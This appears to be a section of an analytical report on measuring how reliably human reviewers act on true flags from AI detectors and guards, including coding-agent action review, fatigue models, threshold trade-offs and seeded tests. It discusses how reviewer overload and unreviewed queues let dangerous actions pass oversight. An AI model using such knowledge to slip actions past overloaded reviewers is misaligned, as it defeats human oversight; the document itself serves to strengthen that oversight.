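Engineers' reluctance to credit a human response without evidence applies to AI review better than their numbers do. A company that claims human review reduces risk tenfold is claiming that reviewers stop 90% of the harmful cases they receive. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, which reduces the risk by a factor of only 1.16 (1 divided by 0.864). Under the conditions set by exida and Fialkowski et al., such review would earn no credit until the company had trained its reviewers and measured their alert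 load.

Layer of protection analysis also multiplies failure probabilities as if safeguards failed independently, but they often don't when two people, or a person and an AI, look at the same evidence. THERP corrects for this. For two operators watching the same panel, Swain and Guttmann assume that either one alone would miss 1 alarm in 10,000, but that when the first misses an alarm, the second also misses it about 15% of the time. The chance that both miss it is then about 1 in 67,000, compared with 1 in 100 million if their misses were independent.

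For stronger dependence, the THERP formula for the second checker's failure probability is (1 + p)/2, where p is that checker's failure probability when working alone. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of all dangerous commands, so the formula predicts that they would approve 93% of those the classifier missed. They approved 95%, but there were only 116 such commands. The correction is small here because the testers caught so few problems to begin with. It is much larger for a reviewer who misses only 10% of problems when working alone, who would be expected to miss 55% of the problems that the AI had already missed.

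## Estimating how often reviewers act on a true AI flag

Plant engineers can look up a failure probability for an operator, but no comparable table exists for people who review AI flags. An organisation has to build its own estimate, and the simplest one multiplies two numbers:

share of harmful cases stopped = h × r

Here h is the detector's hit rate and r is the probability that reviewers act on a true flag. System A, the hypothetical detector, has an h of 0.90. If its reviewers act on 70% of true flags (r = 0.70), they stop 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% of the harmful cases.

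The value of r should come from cases the detector flags, because people and detectors tend to miss the same cases, as Anthropic's testers and classifier did.

The formula also leaves out harmful cases that people find without a flag. If they find a share u of the unflagged harmful cases, they stop a further (1 − h) × u of all harmful cases. For System A this adds little, because only one harmful case in ten goes unflagged.

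### When a lower threshold stops more harm

Suppose System A's developers lower its threshold until the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%. Under the bell-curve assumption, the hit rate rises from 90% to about 98%. The reviewer now receives about 509 flags instead of 109, and precision falls from 8.3% to 1.9%. The change stops more harm only if

0.98 × new r > 0.90 × old r

The new r must therefore be at least 0.90/0.98, or 92%, of the old one. If reviewers used to act on 70% of true flags, they must still act on at least 64%.

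| Threshold | Hit rate | Flags | Precision | r needed to stop 6.3 of 10 harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 17 | 41% | 90% |
| System A | 90% | 109 | 8.3% | 70% |
| Low | 98% | 509 | 1.9% | 64% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 63% |

A detector that already flags 90% of harmful cases has little to gain from a lower threshold. Even if it flagged all 10,000 cases, a fall in r from 70% to 63% would cancel the benefit. Lowering the threshold can help much more when the hit rate is low. Epic's original sepsis model caught 33% of cases, so a threshold that doubled this to 66% would be worthwhile unless staff became less than half as likely to respond.

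The 92% applies to the average response across all true flags. The low threshold adds only 0.8 true flags to the original 9, and the added flags are probably the hardest to judge because their scores were previously too low to flag. If reviewers dismiss all of them and act on the original 9 any less often than before, the organisation is worse off.

The break-even calculation also leaves out the reviewers' time. At two minutes each, 400 extra flags take more than 13 hours to review. An organisation might reasonably reject the lower threshold for that reason even if r didn't fall.

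An organisation can choose between two thresholds knowing only how much r changes from one to the other, but it needs the value of r to work out how much harm still gets through.

### Counting the same effect twice

It is tempting to start with a basic value of r and multiply it by one penalty for low precision and another for heavy load. But precision and load are linked:

flags = (cases × base rate × h) / precision

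For System A, this gives 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.90 / 0.0826 = 109 flags. If the number of cases, the base rate and the hit rate are fixed, precision can fall only if the number of flags rises, so the two penalties would reflect the same change.

This mistake can reverse a decision. Suppose the developers lower the threshold and r falls to 95% of its old value. The share of harm stopped rises from 0.90 times the old r to 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 times the old r, so the change helps slightly. An analyst who counts the 5% fall once for precision and again for load gets 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.884 and wrongly rejects the change.

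Field data make it easy to count the same effect twice. The delays that Bonafide's team measured in 2015 already combine any effects of precision and load, so they can't be used to set a separate penalty for each. Manzey's laboratory results are easier to use for estimating the effect of precision, because load can't explain them.

A safer approach is to estimate separately how often reviewers open, recognise and act on true flags, then multiply the results. Suppose a reviewer can read 200 flags a day and takes them in random order. The reviewer opens all of System A's 109 flags but only 39% of the 509 from the lower threshold. That is far short of the required 92%, even if the extra false alarms don't affect the reviewer's trust or judgement.

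To reach 92%, the organisation would need enough staff to read 468 flags a day. At two minutes each, that would take 15.6 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for all of System A's flags. Sorting the flags by score would avoid most of the problem, because the reviewer would read the original 109 first.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip some outputs or check them less thoroughly. Managers may not notice, because they see only the errors reviewers catch. Suppose System A's caseload doubles, so it produces 18 true flags instead of 9, and r falls from 70% to 50%. Reviewers now catch 9 harmful cases instead of 6.3, which looks like an improvement, but they also miss 9 instead of 2.7.

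Following the steps does not fully separate the effects of precision and load. A reviewer who distrusts the detector may leave flags unopened, and one with a long queue may judge them hastily. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer checks an AI draft only when its risk of error is above a threshold, which rises when reviewer time is scarce. If flags worked the same way, a long queue might make a reviewer skip a flag with a 5% chance of being true but not one with a 50% chance. The effect of load would then depend on precision, so no single multiplier for load could be right.

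Measuring r at several combinations of precision and load would give the best evidence. An organisation that can't run such tests should estimate the combined effect of the threshold change and apply it once.

### Override norms differ between workplaces

Published studies do not support subtracting a standard amount from the estimate when reviewers routinely override flags. For example, emergency and general ward staff override alerts at different rates, but the difference may partly reflect the needs of emergency patients, which are irrelevant to an estimate for people who review bank transactions.

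An organisation can instead give the same test cases to each of its teams, at similar precision and load. Any remaining difference is due to the teams themselves, though it could come from training, staffing or incentives as well as norms. The estimate for each team should use that team's own r, with no further penalty for a bad norm, because the measured r already includes the norm's effect.

An average across teams can hide a team that often fails to act on true flags. Suppose one team acts on 90% of true flags and another on 50%, for an average of 70%. With System A's hit rate, the first team stops 81% of harmful cases and the second stops 45%. An organisation would need about 60 independent tests per team to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a team that acts on 90% of true flags and one that acts on 70%.

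Existing records can help managers decide which teams to test. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log when reviewers override an AI decision and why. If one team gives "known false alarm" as its reason twice as often as others with similar cases, its habits are worth examining. An override log alone can't establish r.

### Models of a reviewer who gets tired

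Some researchers model reviewers who tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a guard that scores 125 coding-agent actions for risk and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, each review lowers their reliability by 2 percentage points until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 is 80% reliable on the 60th review and 20% reliable from the 90th onwards.

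| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest when the guard sends only some actions to the reviewer, because sending too few lets some dangerous actions through and sending too many exhausts the reviewer. Turan says that this result follows from the assumed curve, which nobody has fitted to real people. In a separate calculation that counts every dangerous action sent to the reviewer as caught, the same guard does best by sending almost everything.

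The 64% and 72% figures are poor guides for a real product. The author labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, a far larger share than in ordinary coding. In the model, the reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

Turan also points out that reviewers may disagree about which flags are true, which affects any estimate of r. Three AI personas stood in for human reviewers and labelled the same 125 actions. The "pragmatic" persona called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one 45. A cautious organisation would count many of the pragmatic reviewer's approvals as missed flags, while a more tolerant one would count them as correct. An organisation therefore needs to decide which actions reviewers should stop before it can measure r.

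*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler curve. Its system, FALCON, decides whether an AI or a human expert should classify each image, based partly on how many images the expert has already handled. The simulated expert's accuracy rises to a peak, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. For slides of colon tissue, accuracy starts at 80% to 90%, peaks at 90% to 100% within the first ten images, and eventually falls to 60% to 70%. The decline reaches its halfway point between the 25th and 50th image.

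FALCON did better than the competing methods, which all assume that the expert's accuracy stays constant. Dividing the images between the simulated experts and the AI was better than giving every image to one side only when fatigue made the experts less accurate.

The only human data in the evaluation come from a 1997 study of people reading mammograms. Their rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, with no warm-up at the start. These data support the idea that accuracy can fall during a long session but don't confirm the particular curve Zhang and colleagues use. They also assume that every image is equally tiring and that experts recover fully between sessions.

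The table applies these assumptions to System A to show how much they matter. It assumes that one reviewer handles a day's flags in random order. The FALCON row uses the middle of the range for each setting on the colon slides and the expert's accuracy as a rough substitute for r. The reviewer in the last row reads at most 50 flags and acts on 70% of the true ones among them.

| Assumed reviewer | Harm stopped, strict threshold (17 flags) | Harm stopped, System A (109 flags) | Harm stopped, low threshold (509 flags) |
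|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on every true flag | 70% | 90% | 98% |
| Tires as in FALCON | 63% | 68% | 66% |
| Tires as in Turan's model, capacity 50 | 70% | 64% | 30% |
| Reads at most 50 flags | 49% | 29% | 7% |

The low threshold is best if the reviewer never fails, System A's threshold is best with FALCON's curve, and the strict threshold is best in the other two rows. The two fatigue curves differ mainly in their minimum. In FALCON, an exhausted expert is still right about 65% of the time, so too many flags do limited damage, whereas in Turan's model an exhausted reviewer catches only 20% of dangerous actions.

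The perfect reviewer in the top row is a common simplification. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses it to isolate the effects of the threshold and the review budget. This is reasonable for studying a classifier but risky for setting a threshold for real reviewers.

Neither fatigue model includes the cry-wolf effect. Their simulated reviewers tire as much after 50 true flags as after 50 false ones, so the models can't predict what would happen if precision improved and load stayed the same.

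### What happens to flags that nobody reviews

A model of security analysts in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) seems to lead to the same conclusion as Turan's, but for a different reason. The analyst's accuracy on real attacks stays at 90% however many alerts they review. But when the share of alerts reviewed rises from 12% to 100%, the share of attacks that the whole system detects falls from 97.1% to 88.5%.

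This fall comes from the model's assumption that software acts on every alert nobody reviews, not from fatigue. Under that assumption, an analyst can only release attacks that the software would otherwise have stopped. If unreviewed alerts led to no action, the same formula would show the system stopping more attacks as review increased, from about 11% when analysts reviewed 12% of alerts to 89% when they reviewed them all.

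Full review also prevents many needless responses in this model. In the simulation, where 2% of cases are attacks, moving from 12% review to full review lets through about 17 more attacks per 10,000 cases but prevents nearly 1,170 needless responses. Full review is therefore the better choice unless a missed attack does more than about 68 times as much harm as a needless response. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the case for human review would be even stronger if the automatic response sometimes failed.

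An estimate of r should therefore state what happens when nobody reads a flag. If software blocks the flagged action until a person releases it, the harm is still prevented, but if the flag only joins a queue, it prevents nothing. The same overloaded reviewer could have an r close to 100% with blocking and close to zero with a queue, although blocking would also delay many harmless actions until someone released them.

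### Measuring r with seeded test cases

An organisation can measure r directly by placing known problems among its reviewers' ordinary cases. Two regulators suggest similar tests. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, proposes making regular "anomaly injections" and recording each operator's accuracy and speed. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful.

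The number of tests depends on the claim the organisation wants to support. Suppose it wants to show that reviewers fail on fewer than 10% of true flags. If the real failure probability were exactly 10%, reviewers would catch 28 test cases in a row 5.2% of the time and 29 in a row 4.7%. The organisation therefore needs 29 catches in 29 independent tests to support the claim with 95% confidence. If reviewers miss one case, it needs 46 tests.

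| Claim about the failure probability | Tests needed with no misses | Tests needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Below 20% | 14 | 22 |
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |

The organisation should choose the number of tests in advance. If it keeps adding tests until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Many good reviewers will also fail a short test, since someone who catches 95% of true flags has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that reviewers catch fewer than 90% of true flags.

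These numbers assume that the tests are independent, but repeated tests of the same few people usually aren't. Hossain and colleagues collected 960 decisions from 80 people who saw recurring types of scenario, and they warn that treating the decisions as independent would overstate their precision. If an organisation tests three reviewers ten times each, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, a standard approximation says that the 30 tests provide as much information as 30/(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 8, independent ones. Even if the reviewers passed all 30, the organisation could conclude only that the failure probability was below roughly 30%.

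The choice of test cases can matter just as much. In Yan's experiment, leaving out the phone call to the airport, which most people allowed, would have raised the rejection rate for unrequested actions from 60% to 68% in the group asked to approve or reject every action. Testing reviewers only with flagrant cases doesn't show how they handle less obvious ones, so the test set should resemble the true flags that the detector produces, including the confusing ones.

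If the organisation inserts the test cases before the detector, it can measure both h and r by counting how many cases the detector flags and how many of those the reviewer stops. Estimating r this way takes more test cases, because the harmful cases that the detector misses give no information about the reviewer.

Testing can also change how well reviewers perform. Three seeded cases a day would give an organisation about 30 tests in two working weeks, and would raise the share of real problems among System A's flags only slightly, from 8.3% to 10.7%, counting the seeded cases as real. But in a stream of approval prompts where 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, adding one test for every 100 prompts would make dangerous-looking prompts eleven times as common. People are more likely to catch a target when targets are more common, so the tests could make reviewers look better than they would be without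 them.

Reviewers who know that tests exist may also pay more attention. EDPS lists anomaly injections as a way to both maintain and measure operators' attention. An organisation that seeds cases permanently should use the measured r, because it reflects reviewers' normal working conditions. If the organisation tests for one month and then stops, r may fall. To find out how much the tests help, it could seed cases at a high rate in some teams and a low rate in others, then compare the teams' results on the same rare cases.

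### Whether the measured rate will last

A test in the first week can't show how reviewers will behave after six months of false alarms. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose measuring a habituation effect by comparing, at a given date, people who have used the algorithm all along with people using it for the first time.

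Suppose that after six months, reviewers without an AI stop 20% of harmful cases, those who have just received it stop 60%, and those who have used it throughout stop 45%. The AI initially adds 40 percentage points, and habituation then removes 15, leaving an overall benefit of 25. A trial that compared only long-term users with reviewers who had no AI would measure the 25-point benefit but not the initial 40-point gain.

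To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people the AI throughout, giving others none, and randomly choosing when the rest start or stop using it. Random start dates would avoid the problem with Anthropic's late-session result, which may have come from a more careless group of testers. The design also shows how people perform after they lose an AI they relied on. If they do worse than people who never had it, the AI may have weakened their skills.

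*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that such a loss is likely, because people who delegate work to AI get less practice at the judgement that oversight requires. The position paper draws on studies of critical thinking and of skills lost through automation. It is a reason to repeat the tests, but it doesn't measure how quickly r declines, so it gives no basis for a yearly discount.

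The right interval between tests is uncertain. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss repeating them after the AI system or the staff changes. A new threshold is an obvious reason to retest, because it changes both precision and reviewers' workload. Langer and colleagues also warn that such tests take money and expertise, and that the results may not carry over to other settings. They suggest that a cheaper checklist could come first, followed by a test if the result is unclear. But a checklist can show only that reviewers had training and a stop button, and someone with both may still approve a dangerous action.

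### Borrowed numbers

An organisation without its own measurements may want to borrow a figure. Industrial safety analysts commonly assume that an operator fails on 10% of alarms, while Anthropic's testers failed on 86% of dangerous commands. At System A's hit rate, reviewers would stop about 8.1 of 10 harmful cases using the industrial figure and about 1.2 using the testers' figure.

Neither number is a reliable estimate for other settings. The 10% figure is for a clear alarm, a known response and enough time, and a reviewer of flagged conversations may have none of these. The 86% figure comes from people who were busy coding, whereas System A's reviewers would see only cases already flagged as suspicious, and reviewing them could be their whole job.

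The organisation can also calculate the minimum r from the protection it needs. If System A's reviewers must stop at least half of all harmful cases, r has to be at least 0.50/0.90, or about 56%. The industrial figure is well above this threshold and the testers' figure is far below it, so the decision depends on a measurement the organisation doesn't yet have. Six catches in six independent tests would be enough to support an r above 56% with 95% confidence.
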